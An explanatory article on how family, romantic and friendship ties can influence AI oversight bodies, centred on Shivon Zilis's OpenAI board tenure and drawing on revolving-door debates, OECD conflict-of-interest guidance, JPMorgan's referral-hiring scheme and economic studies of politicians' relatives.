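# Family and personal ties as channels of influence over AI oversight bodies

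## What personal ties are and how they can reach an AI oversight body

A personal tie is a relationship by blood, marriage, romance, shared household or close friendship between a person who oversees a company and someone with a stake in that company. Such ties matter in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because developers of advanced systems answer to a few small groups: their own boards, outside organisations that test their models, and government agencies. A developer that wants lenient oversight can hire an overseer's spouse or befriend the overseer. It may also benefit from a marriage that nobody entered into for that purpose. Governments have long had rules on this kind of influence for judges and civil servants, but the rules in AI are newer and there are few known cases.

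The case with the fullest public record is that of Shivon Zilis, a technology investor and executive who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She has four children with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Most of what outsiders know about the tie comes from testimony and private messages in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and two of its other founders, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman.

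### The Zilis case

Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016. According to Local News Matters, Brockman offered her the post of chief operating officer, but she proposed instead to advise for ten hours a week without pay. She met Musk through this work, and they had what she called a "one-off" romantic encounter. She later took senior jobs at his companies. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start to pull away. Musk chose "close and friendly" and added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). Two years later, Altman invited Zilis to join OpenAI's board.

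Toward the end of 2020 Musk offered to father children for Zilis, and she had twins by in vitro fertilisation in 2021. She had signed a confidentiality agreement and told no one, not even her own father, who the twins' father was, according to a CNN report by Hadas Gold in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Her fellow directors did not know either. In July 2022 Business Insider told Zilis that it was about to publish the story, and she testified that she then informed Altman and Brockman. Brockman, however, testified that he had learned of Musk's paternity from the press and that Zilis had described the relationship as "entirely platonic".

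The board then had to decide whether Zilis could stay. Luciano-Adams reported Brockman's testimony that other directors wanted to remove her and that he and Altman voted to keep her. "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control," he said. Brockman had been her friend for more than a decade, and she considered Altman a friend, so two people with personal ties to her helped decide whether her tie to Musk was a problem. Brockman was a defendant when he testified, and his lawyers were accusing Zilis of helping Musk, so he had a reason to stress how much he had trusted her.

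In 2023 the board approved an agreement under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property. Zilis voted for it, as she had for an earlier Microsoft deal in 2021. Musk attacked the 2023 agreement and later told the court that it was when the other founders "stole the charity". Her vote is the best evidence that her tie to Musk did not influence her, since she supported an agreement that he came to oppose. The evidence would be stronger if she had known his view when she voted, but she testified that her own opinion of OpenAI changed after he criticised the investment, which suggests that he objected after the vote.

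She left the board the same year, telling a friend in messages that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known". *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes another of these messages, in which Zilis wrote that there was "nothing to be done" once the father of her children had set up a rival and meant to hire OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's lawyers alleged that she had known of Musk's plans for a competitor before the public did, while she still owed her loyalty to OpenAI. The first message is consistent with that allegation, because in it she attributed her resignation to other people finding out about the project.

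Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Zilis was at first a co-plaintiff but withdrew before the trial, where she testified on 6 May 2026. OpenAI argued that she had been Musk's source inside the organisation. Its lawyer William Savitt said that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* described messages that OpenAI's lawyers used to try to show that she had kept Musk informed of its decisions after he left the board. Zilis denied this. Asked whether funnelling information to Musk had been part of her job as a director, she answered "Certainly not", and she testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she was on the board. When questioned about divided loyalties, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

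How much of OpenAI's charge holds up depends on the dates. The most damaging message, about keeping information flowing, is from 2018, two years before Zilis joined the board and three before the twins were born. She was then an adviser to OpenAI and an employee of Musk, and both sides knew it. By her account, both used her as a go-between because the founders were "kind of bad at speaking to each other". Gold's report for CNN concluded that the court evidence indicated she remained a conduit until Musk started his own AI company in 2023. This is a reporter's interpretation of the exhibits, and Zilis disputed it under oath.

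The trial did not settle the matter. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit was three years, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Zilis's messages probably bore most directly on that defence. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

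### Conflicts of interest and the usual safeguards

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to decide on behalf of one party and another interest or loyalty that could sway the decision, whether or not it does. Zilis had a conflict from the day she joined the board, because she worked for Musk while he and OpenAI were competing for some of the same researchers. Having twins with him deepened it. Whether she ever acted on the conflict is much harder to tell from outside.

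The "stake" in the definition of a personal tie covers more than shares. A developer's employees, suppliers and competitors all have a stake in it. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million and hoped to recruit from it, but he no longer ran any part of it. The Zilis case is unusual because the suspected beneficiary was an outsider who wanted to compete with the developer. The usual worry about AI oversight is that a developer will use people close to its overseers to make them more lenient. The tie works in much the same way in both cases, but here the harm would have fallen on OpenAI and not, at least directly, on the public that its board was supposed to protect.

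Institutions' standard tools for handling conflicts include disclosure, recusal and waivers. Disclosure means declaring a tie or interest to the body or to the public. Zilis disclosed hers to two colleagues some months after the birth, when a news story was coming. Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict. She did not recuse herself from the Microsoft votes, and in 2021 her colleagues could not have cited the children as a reason for her to do so, because they did not know about the tie. A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict, and the board granted something close to one when it let her remain in 2022.

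A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which a person may not take a certain job, or may not handle matters that involve a former or future employer. Such a rule could have kept anyone who had recently worked for Musk off OpenAI's board. It would not have covered the tie created by having children with him, because parenthood has no end date from which the period could start.

### The bodies that a tie can reach

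An oversight body, in the sense used here, is any group that can check an AI developer. The label covers bodies with very different powers:

- A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Altman in November 2023 before he returned a few days later.
- An internal safety board reviews models before release. OpenAI and Microsoft created one together, the Deployment Safety Board, although the former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of a model without its approval.
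- A foundation or trust can sit above the company and hold it to a public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit arm, and the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board.
- A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices.
- A government agency can investigate a developer or set conditions on what it does. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did the latter in 2025, when they let OpenAI restructure.
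- An expert panel advises a company or an agency and usually has no power beyond the weight of its advice.

How much influence a personal tie gives depends on what the tied person can do. A director has a vote and hears confidential plans. An evaluator has no vote on a release but writes the report that others rely on and decides which odd results need more testing. A civil servant may only choose which complaint to open first. Because most of these bodies are small, one conflicted member can hold a large share of the votes, such as a fifth on a panel of five, and hear the whole discussion.

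Personal ties are also hard to avoid because the field is small. Zilis told the court that she accepted the board seat partly because few people wanted to pursue advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. She had met Musk through Altman and Brockman. People who know enough to oversee a developer have often studied with its staff, worked with them or married them, and a body that rejected everyone with such ties would lose some of its most capable candidates.

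### Four channels of influence

A personal tie can affect oversight in at least four ways, which differ in what passes between the people involved, whether money changes hands, and whether anyone has to intend the result.

The most familiar channel is a material benefit that goes to the relative rather than the overseer, such as a job, a raise, a consulting contract or a grant of shares. Suppose that an evaluator's wife works for the developer whose model he is testing, and that she receives part of her pay in company stock. A finding that delays the model's release could lower the value of what the household owns. The developer may have hired her to please him, or it may have hired her on merit years before he took up testing. His incentive is the same in both cases, so a search for corrupt intent would miss much of the problem. The benefit can also be only a prospect. When Zilis was about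 to leave OpenAI's board, her friend suggested that Musk should put her on the board of "the new thing" instead. That would have benefited the overseer herself, but a company could hold out the prospect of a job to an overseer's brother in the same way.

Private information is a second channel, and it requires no payment. OpenAI accused Zilis of passing on such information. It can be as ordinary as the date of an inspection, the name of a wavering director or a draft finding. For AI evaluators, the test questions are also sensitive, because a developer that knows in advance how an outsider will test its model can train the model to pass. Someone may share this information deliberately, as a favour or out of conviction, but it can also leak by accident, because people who share a house overhear phone calls and notice who is working late.

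Information also travels in the other direction. If Zilis knew early about Musk's plans for a rival, as OpenAI alleged, she harmed OpenAI by not telling her colleagues. A voting record does not help detect either kind of flow. A director can vote against a friend's wishes and still keep him informed, so Zilis's vote for the Microsoft agreement counts in her favour on loyalty but is almost no evidence for or against the charge that she was a source. Directors can only pass on what they know, however, and both Zilis and Toner complained that management had released products without telling the board beforehand.

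The third channel is loyalty or sympathy, which can influence an overseer without any exchange and without anyone intending it. An overseer who is fond of someone at the company hears that person's side of each dispute first, and in its most persuasive form. She may come to find the company's explanations reasonable where a stranger would have asked for documents. She can sincerely believe that she is impartial, so her own assurance is weak evidence either way. Zilis's testimony shows how hard this influence is to identify. Her opinion of OpenAI soured after Musk criticised the Microsoft investment and after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped restore Altman to his post in 2023. She may have adopted Musk's opinion because of who he was to her, or because he had a good argument that events then bore out. Her change of mind fits both explanations, and she herself may not know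 which is right.

The last of the four channels is fear of harming a relative's career. An agency official whose daughter is a junior researcher at a developer may have to decide whether to investigate that developer. She may expect a hostile finding to harm her daughter's prospects there, including her future pay. The developer need not threaten anyone, and its managers may not know that the two are related. This channel differs from the material benefit because the company gives nothing. The relative already has the job, and the overseer is influenced by worry about it. The influence is also likely to lead to omissions, such as a question the official does not ask or a case she puts off, which are harder to notice than a favourable ruling. Nothing in the testimony about Zilis points to this channel.

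A single tie can create several channels of influence at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. Zilis drew a salary from Musk's companies, raised his children, considered him a friend and had carried messages between him and OpenAI's founders for years. Even if her conduct on the board had clearly favoured him, an observer could not have told whether the reason was her job, her family or her honest opinion.

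### Ties, shareholdings and the revolving door

Two other sources of influence often appear in the same discussions, and both are easier to regulate than a personal tie.

One kind of conflict is the overseer's own financial interest. While Zilis was on OpenAI's board, management proposed a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, which they disclosed, and they did not vote. This is the standard procedure, and it was possible because a shareholding has an owner and a value that the board can record in its minutes. Zilis was still uneasy, and testified that the proposal came "super out of left field" and rested on speculative technology. Two directors who recuse themselves from a vote can still be the most senior people in the company that wants the deal.

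An official can usually end a conflict of interest over shares by selling them, but has no similar way to end a tie to a sister. The law narrows this gap in one respect, through imputation, a rule that treats certain relatives' financial interests as the official's own. The rule does not address affection or conversation at home.

A gift to an overseer also counts as the overseer's own interest, even when it comes from a friend, because the overseer is the one who benefits. Brockman testified that Musk had offered free Tesla cars, which Brockman took as an attempt to influence him, though he accepted one.

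The other source is the revolving door, the movement of people between an oversight body and the companies it oversees. An official who came from a developer may keep its habits of thought, and one who hopes to work there next may avoid offending it. Cooling-off rules can work because these career moves have dates, most of them visible on a curriculum vitae, so somebody can count the months since the person left. A marriage or close friendship appears on no curriculum vitae and can exist or begin while the official is in office. Zilis's fellow directors knew where she worked, but they did not know who the father of her children was until a news site found out.

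The categories overlap. Former colleagues become friends, and a company can hire an official's son when a cooling-off rule stops it from hiring the official. Still, evidence about one category cannot be assumed to apply to another. An official may favour a former employer because she hopes to return there. Her husband's job at the same company would instead give her a household income to protect and someone at home who will hear about the decision.

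## Three views on how strictly to treat personal ties

People who study conflicts of interest disagree about whether an official whose husband works for an AI developer should oversee that developer. Supporters of separation would move her to other work. People who put competence first would keep her if she knows the subject better than anyone else available. Supporters of a third approach, disclose and manage, would have her declare the marriage and let someone else decide which matters she must stay out of. Nearly all the published arguments are about former employers and future jobs, not relatives, and some of them don't apply well to a marriage.

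### Separation

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive US watchdog group, has made the most direct case for separation in AI. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior officials who had gone to work for AI companies, their lobbyists or their investors. A newsletter nine days later, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counted 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. It urged a future Democratic administration not to give such people senior posts, "especially in AI policy or procurement-focused roles". The counts do not measure whether the companies gained anything from the hires.

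The group worries about relationships as well as money. In *Caring About Corporate Conflicts is Cool* (2025), it argued that someone who moves from a company to a government post and back can earn favour with government colleagues and "even mentor or promote their own future regulators". A developer that hires a former official may also get access to her friends in the agency.

Favours between friends are hard to prove, so a rule that required proof would rarely apply. Jeff Hauser, executive director of the Revolving Door Project, and David Segal instead put the burden of proof on the person with the tie. In a 2020 essay that the group quotes, they wrote that past professional ties create "only a rebuttable presumption, which can be outweighed by enough positive evidence". They would let Gary Gensler's record outweigh his past in finance, because he pushed for tougher rules on derivatives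 as chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The group is stricter about people leaving office, and would bar senior regulators from going straight to work in the industry they oversaw.

If a presumption of this kind applied to families, an overseer whose brother works at a developer would have to show why she should stay. That might be difficult for a new evaluator, who would not have the kind of public record Gensler had of decisions that went against his old industry.

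An overseer can also lose the public's trust because of a tie, even if she does nothing wrong. Joe Bak-Coleman made this argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing of AI. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many of the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. "Independence here is not something one self-asserts," he wrote. In his view, it depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. He asked readers how they would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

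This argument is strongest for outside evaluators, because most of them cannot order a developer to do anything and their reports matter only if people believe them. But if perception decides who is independent, a developer could discredit a demanding evaluator by publicising a harmless friendship.

Bak-Coleman addressed family ties in a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He imagined a brother and sister who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to found an evaluator, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the Forum's checklist for evaluators would catch any of these conflicts. His remedies are milder than his criticism, since the rules he holds up as models,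 from medicine and scientific publishing, mostly require people to declare their ties. One, for US heart-disease guidelines, lets a panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not the vote.

The economist Luigi Zingales has called for rules on the revolving door as one of the main ways to prevent regulatory capture, according to ProMarket, the publication he founded. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014) reported that Dieter Zinnbauer of the campaign group Transparency International had concluded that the weight of the evidence pointed to a serious problem, although the blog's author thought many of the concerns might be overblown. Zingales and Zinnbauer were writing about officials' careers, not their families.

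### Competence first

In *Against Being Against the Revolving Door* (2013), Wharton professor David Zaring called the revolving door's power to explain regulatory failure "remarkably overstated", especially in law enforcement. He argued that most officials have "plenty of reasons to do a good job", and that doing one may even raise what they can earn later in the private sector. If he is right, an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be thorough, because thoroughness shows that she is worth hiring. That incentive does not apply to family ties, because a strict inspection may show the inspector's skill but does not help her brother's career at the company she inspected.

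*Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) cites the journalist Steven Pearlstein as arguing that regulators need to understand the industry and that personal connections to them are not a serious problem. The podcast host Ezra Klein also argued that regulators need such knowledge, in criticizing the Revolving Door Project: "you need to have that level of knowledge about the thing you're regulating". The project replied that it had never opposed anyone purely for having worked in the private sector. It added that a Google programmer might bring useful skills to government, while the company's head of government affairs probably would not. Klein and the project therefore disagree less than his criticism suggests, at least about technical staff.

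Some research supports the competence view. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), a study of financial firms that hired former US regulators, concluded that expertise explained the hires better than an exchange of favours did. That finding concerns former officials, who bring their knowledge with them. An official's son has no such knowledge unless he acquired it himself, so hiring him needs a different innocent explanation. The most likely one is that experts in a small field often marry and befriend one another.

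Strict separation can keep qualified people out of AI oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models, has a small staff with a reputation for some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, so a flat ban on former lab employees would have excluded him.

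CAISI also lost a director with such a background in April 2026, when the Trump administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Burns was a former Anthropic employee, and none of the reports mentions a family tie. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's milder account that Burns was still going through onboarding when it chose Chris Fall instead. Because the motive is disputed, the case is poor evidence about conflict-of-interest rules. But if Transformer is right, it suggests that strict separation can give a government a pretext for removing an expert it wants gone for other reasons.

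*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes letting recent employees of AI companies work on audits when a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive. They would be subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such tie. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for most people and public registers of conflicts, so it puts competence first only in exceptional cases.

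*Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy for a charity called the Long-Term Future Fund, contains the most detailed argument about personal ties in a small field. The fund's part-time committee expected many of its grants to go to people it already knew. The committee member who drafted the policy called recusal "a pretty bad tool" because, for most grants, only one or two members knew enough to judge the project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The full committee could spend no more than about an hour on each grant, too little time for the informed members to pass on what they knew. If an informed member stood aside, the others would either miss a good project or take that member's word for it, in which case their votes would show only how far they trusted that member.

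Critics of the draft answered that a recused member could still supply information, and that the other members would then have to investigate the grant themselves. One critic thought even close friendship should require recusal.

Despite his doubts, the drafter accepted recusal for close relatives and for romantic partners, including former partners for a year after the relationship ended. If a member's partner merely worked for the applicant, the draft required only public disclosure, and only if the member voted and the grant went ahead. An AI evaluator whose wife works for the developer is in much the same position, but the leniency is harder to defend there, because trusting a biased colleague may lead an evaluator to tell the public that a dangerous model is safe, whereas in grantmaking it may waste some money.

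### Disclose and manage

Governments have mostly chosen the approach in the guidelines for public officials published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly wealthy democracies. The OECD (2003) rejected a general ban on private interests, arguing that overly strict rules could infringe other rights, prove "unworkable or counter-productive in practice" or deter people from seeking public office. Every official has a private life, so conflicts of interest "cannot simply be avoided or prohibited".

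The OECD counts family interests and relationships with people in the same household among the private interests that can create a conflict, whether or not they sway the official. The conflict is apparent if a tie only looks as if it could influence her, and potential if it would arise only once she took on certain duties. If a private interest has corrupted a decision, the OECD calls that misconduct or abuse of office rather than a conflict of interest. The OECD would therefore act before anyone has proved a favour, as would supporters of separation, but they disagree about what to do next.

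Under the OECD's procedure, an official declares her interests when she takes up a post. She updates the declaration regularly, usually every year, and promptly if her circumstances change. Senior officials' declarations will often be public, while a junior official may need to tell only her managers. The OECD warns that declaring an interest "does not in itself resolve a conflict". A manager has to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would think the organisation's integrity was at risk, and then choose a remedy. If the conflict is unlikely to recur often, the official can stand aside from the decision and receive none of the papers. A continuing conflict may call for a change of duties, and resignation is reserved for serious conflicts that nothing else can resolve.

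Some of the OECD's remedies work only for financial interests. An official can sell her shares or put them in a blind trust, where someone else manages them without telling her what she holds. Her manager has fewer options for a personal tie, and most of them take her off some of her work.

The OECD wrote its guidelines for governments, not company boards. But in the Zilis case, OpenAI's board had neither prompt declarations nor a neutral judge, which shows how much this approach depends on both.

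AI evaluators have largely adopted disclosure as well. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest". It also bans developers outright from owning or governing the evaluator, having other significant business with it or making any payment depend on its findings. These bans apply to organisations, and none concerns an employee's family. METR, a nonprofit that has assessed risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The test in its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is much the same test as Bak-Coleman's, but METR applies it to itself, case by case.

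Some supporters of disclosure see limits to it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts but describes political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify and contain. Affection for a friend is probably as hard to identify as an ideology, since it leaves no financial record.

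Judging each tie separately also requires some idea of which ties matter most. Eckstein and colleagues complain that the revolving-door debate is "largely binary" and want restrictions to vary with the agency an official leaves and the kind of firm he joins. Applying the same reasoning to family ties would mean treating a cousin in a developer's sales office differently from a husband who runs the team that trains its models.

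### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle part of it. Four questions matter most.

1. Do firms gain anything when they employ or befriend people close to officials? If they usually gain nothing, strict separation sacrifices expertise mainly for the sake of appearances. Bak-Coleman's argument about trust would still stand, because the public can lose confidence in an overseer who did the company no favours.

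2. When firms do gain, is the reason favour or skill? It can be both. The McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight—or Soften It?* describes a trade-off in which the same hire brings expertise to an agency and may also use her power to help a former employer. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare people who are equally able but differ in their ties.

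3. Can anyone find a tie that the people involved want to hide? Disclosure depends on this most obviously, but so does separation, since nobody can exclude an overseer for a relationship they have never heard of. If hidden ties are common and hard to find, strict rules may mainly penalise honest people.

4. Does each rule still work in a field as small as AI? Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first evaluation from inside a developer, in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. A rule that removes one conflicted person from an agency of thousands costs little. In an assessment with a staff of one, it removes the whole team, and the colleague who takes over may well know the same people.

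## Whether firms gain by employing officials' relatives

The most detailed evidence that a company gained from hiring officials' relatives comes from the US bank JPMorgan Chase. From 2006 to 2013, its investment bank in Hong Kong gave jobs and internships to relatives and friends of clients and officials in Asia, under a scheme that staff called the "Sons and Daughters Program". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2016) describes how the scheme worked and quotes the bankers' emails. Most of the officials were executives of Chinese state-owned companies with banking business to award, so they were closer to customers than to regulators.

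### JPMorgan's referral hires

A referral usually began when an official or a client's executive asked a JPMorgan banker to find a job for a son, daughter or family friend. Applicants without a sponsor faced several rounds of interviews, and one of the bank's recruiters put their chance of a summer internship at one in 1,000, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2022). Referred candidates did not have to compete or meet a minimum grade requirement, and the bank asked them easier questions. They received the same titles as other junior bankers, but many did minor work such as proofreading, and some colleagues called them "photocopiers".

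JPMorgan's rules prohibited hiring people to win business. A banker who wanted to hire a referred candidate had to fill in a questionnaire that asked what benefit the bank expected. Support staff handed out forms with the answer "no expected benefit" already filled in. In 2010 one banker wrote that a hire would strengthen the bank's position as adviser on share offerings worth more than $500 million. After a paralegal objected, he wrote instead that it would not benefit the firm. The lawyer reviewing the request never saw the first answer, and the hire went ahead. The reviewers rejected no referrals from 2007 through 2012.

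In 2009 senior bankers decided to tie the hires more closely to revenue. One told the regional chief executive that a sons-and-daughters programme had "an almost linear relationship" with winning business in China. Under the new criteria, a full-time referral needed a "directly attributable linkage to business opportunity", and requests from people who would soon be choosing a bank took priority. Most of these hires got a one-year contract, which the bank normally extended only if they brought in another profitable deal. For places on a summer training course, the manager in charge suggested a minimum of $3 million in fees from the referring client.

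The bankers also kept a spreadsheet titled "Referral Hires vs Revenue". It listed the type of job, the date of hire, the person's relationship to the client or official, and the revenue from that client. In March 2011 staff estimated that referring clients had brought in more than $14 million in 2009 and $19 million in 2010, and they expected another $21 million in 2011.

One of the hires shows how an exchange could work. In 2009 an executive at a state-owned Chinese energy company wanted his son to work for JPMorgan in New York. He asked for help from a friend at a state-owned financial institution that was about to choose banks for its stock-market listing. Several New York teams interviewed the son and rejected him. The Hong Kong bankers believed they could lose their role in the listing if they refused him, so they arranged a one-year post for him in New York anyway. JPMorgan won a significant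 role in April 2010 and made more than $23 million in net profit from it. In June a banker wrote that the friend "did deliver" the listing.

The bank had also tried to use this young man as a source during his earlier internship in Hong Kong, when a banker asked him to get confidential information about potential clients through his father. He did not provide any. The same banker later told him he would have to "bring in a deal" to get a permanent job.

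JPMorgan made about 200 referral hires. In *JPMorgan Chase Paying $264 Million to Settle FCPA Charges* (2016), the SEC said that foreign officials had requested about 100 of them and that the bank had won or kept business worth more than $100 million in revenue as a result. In *JPMorgan's Investment Bank In Hong Kong Agrees To Pay $72 Million Penalty*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York put the profit from Chinese state-owned companies at $35 million or more. JPMorgan paid about $264 million to three US authorities, more than twice the revenue, so the scheme was profitable only as long as nobody outside the bank found out.

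Records like these can prove intent, which statistics cannot. If banks that employ many officials' children win more business from those officials, the reason might be that the children are good bankers, or that the banks with the most clients get the most applications from clients' families. The emails rule out both explanations for some of JPMorgan's hires, because in those cases the bankers wrote that the candidate was not good enough and named the deal they hoped to win by hiring him.

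The records are weaker evidence of how much the bank gained. The $100 million is the revenue from state-owned companies that had referred candidates, and JPMorgan would probably have won some of that business anyway. Bankers who wanted to keep placing candidates also had a motive to credit the hires with deals. One of them thought a competitor had 25 such hires, so part of the benefit may have been keeping up with other banks. The SEC seldom tried to isolate what a particular hire had earned the bank. It did so for a relative JPMorgan hired in 2007 while negotiating its fee for a listing, and it attributed more than $3.3 million in extra net profit partly to that hire.

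Senior staff believed that the hires worked. Fang Fang, who ran the bank's investment banking in China, said it had lost specific business because it had no summer programme for clients' relatives. He later contested the Federal Reserve's case against him, but in 2022 an administrative judge found that the undisputed evidence showed misconduct and recommended a ruling against him.

### What politicians' relatives gain

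The JPMorgan case cannot show how common such hiring is. To find out, economists have looked at whether politicians' relatives do better at work, and they have to allow for the fact that political families are often well off before anyone takes office. A common solution is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that a town elects a new councillor and that average yearly earnings develop as follows:

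| Group | Before the election | After the election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The councillor's relatives | €20,000 | €21,700 | €1,700 |
| Workers with no relative in office | €18,500 | €19,500 | €1,000 |

The relatives earn €1,500 more than the other workers before the election and €2,200 more after it. Their pay rises by €1,700 over that period, while the other workers' pay rises by €1,000. The difference, €700, is the estimated effect of having a relative in office.

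This estimate is correct only if the relatives' pay would otherwise have grown by the same €1,000. If the family's business was already growing, and its success helped the councillor win, the estimate would include growth that the election did not cause. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' earnings moved in parallel in the years before the election.

In *Politics in the Family*, Gagliarducci and Manacorda (2016) used this method on Italian records from 1985 to 2011. They had the earnings of about 925,000 private-sector workers and a list of some 525,000 people who had held political office, mostly in town government. They treated people born in the same municipality as family if the first three consonants of their surnames matched. When one more member of such a "family" took office, the others' earnings rose by an average of €112 a year, or 0.57 percent.

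The authors estimated that only 16 percent of the people in these groups were close relatives, and assumed the rest gained nothing. Dividing €112 by 0.16 gives €700 a year for each close relative, about 3.5 percent of average earnings. For comparison, they cited an estimate that an extra year of education raises earnings in Italy by 5.3 percent.

The timing supports their interpretation. Relatives' earnings began to rise in the year the politician first took office, after showing no unusual trend in the previous five years. The effect was about three times as large for politicians who served two or more terms as for those who served one. It also lasted after politicians left office, but the evidence from departures is less reliable because relatives' earnings had often begun to slip beforehand.

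The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 3.5 percent figure depends on a simulation of how many relatives a typical worker has. When the researchers compared workers only with others born in the same town, the effect on earnings shrank to about a fifth of its size. They attributed the drop to their matching method, because the same-town comparison group contained more real relatives with different surnames. That is plausible, but local economic conditions missing from the main estimate could also explain part of the drop.

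The final version of the study gave somewhat different totals. According to the American Economic Association's *Clean hands and dirty jobs* (2020), winning an office brought a politician's family about €10,000 in extra private-sector earnings, and family ties accounted for at least 0.4 percent of private-sector jobs. Families gained more when the official had a larger budget or more regulatory control over industries. Families of the highest-level officials did not gain more, possibly because the press and the public watch those officials more closely.

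Fafchamps and Labonne (2016), in *Do Politicians' Relatives get Better Jobs?*, found a similar advantage in the Philippines. They used a government survey of 20 million people, taken between the local elections of 2007 and 2010, and identified relatives by family name. Relatives of serving officials were 0.48 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a managerial job, a relative increase of more than 19 percent.

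Fafchamps and Labonne compared relatives of politicians who won in 2007 with relatives of politicians who won in 2010, after the survey. The later winners' families were also politically successful but did not yet have the office. Relatives of candidates who narrowly lost in 2007 were an obvious alternative, but they seemed to suffer for their connection, perhaps because the winners kept them out of good jobs. Using them would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of having a relative in office.

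The Philippine result may reflect little hiring by companies, because the survey did not show whether the managers worked for a business or for the government. The extra jobs equalled 2.8 percent of public-sector managerial posts in each municipality, so mayors and councillors could have created the whole effect by appointing their own relatives.

*Dynastic Political Rents?* (Folke, Persson and Rickne, 2017) used close elections in Sweden to estimate that when someone became mayor, their children's average earnings rose by about 15 percent, while their siblings gained nothing. The researchers thought improper allocation of jobs was unlikely to be the reason, although the earnings figure alone could easily be mistaken for evidence of nepotism. The mayors' children were more likely to put off higher education and stay in the municipality to work, and people with jobs earn more than students.

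Qiu (2026), in *Fathers in Offices, Sons in Jobs*, linked local officials in Ohio between 1912 and 1929 to their children in the US census. The sons were already of working age before their fathers took office. By 1940 they earned about 13 percent more than similar men whose fathers had not held office, while daughters did not benefit. Some of the sons had found jobs in local government, though the effect on government jobs was much smaller in cities that had adopted civil service rules limiting officials' discretion over hiring. Other sons had moved into office jobs at private companies.

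### Whether the employers gain too

All four studies measured what happened to relatives, who can gain even when their employers do not. A shopkeeper may hire the mayor's son in the hope of a permit that never comes, or because he has known the boy for years. The Italian records identified each employer only by an anonymous number, so Gagliarducci and Manacorda could not check whether an employer later received a contract or licence. In the 2020 version of *Politics in the Family*, they called their results "consistent with" an exchange between firms and politicians.

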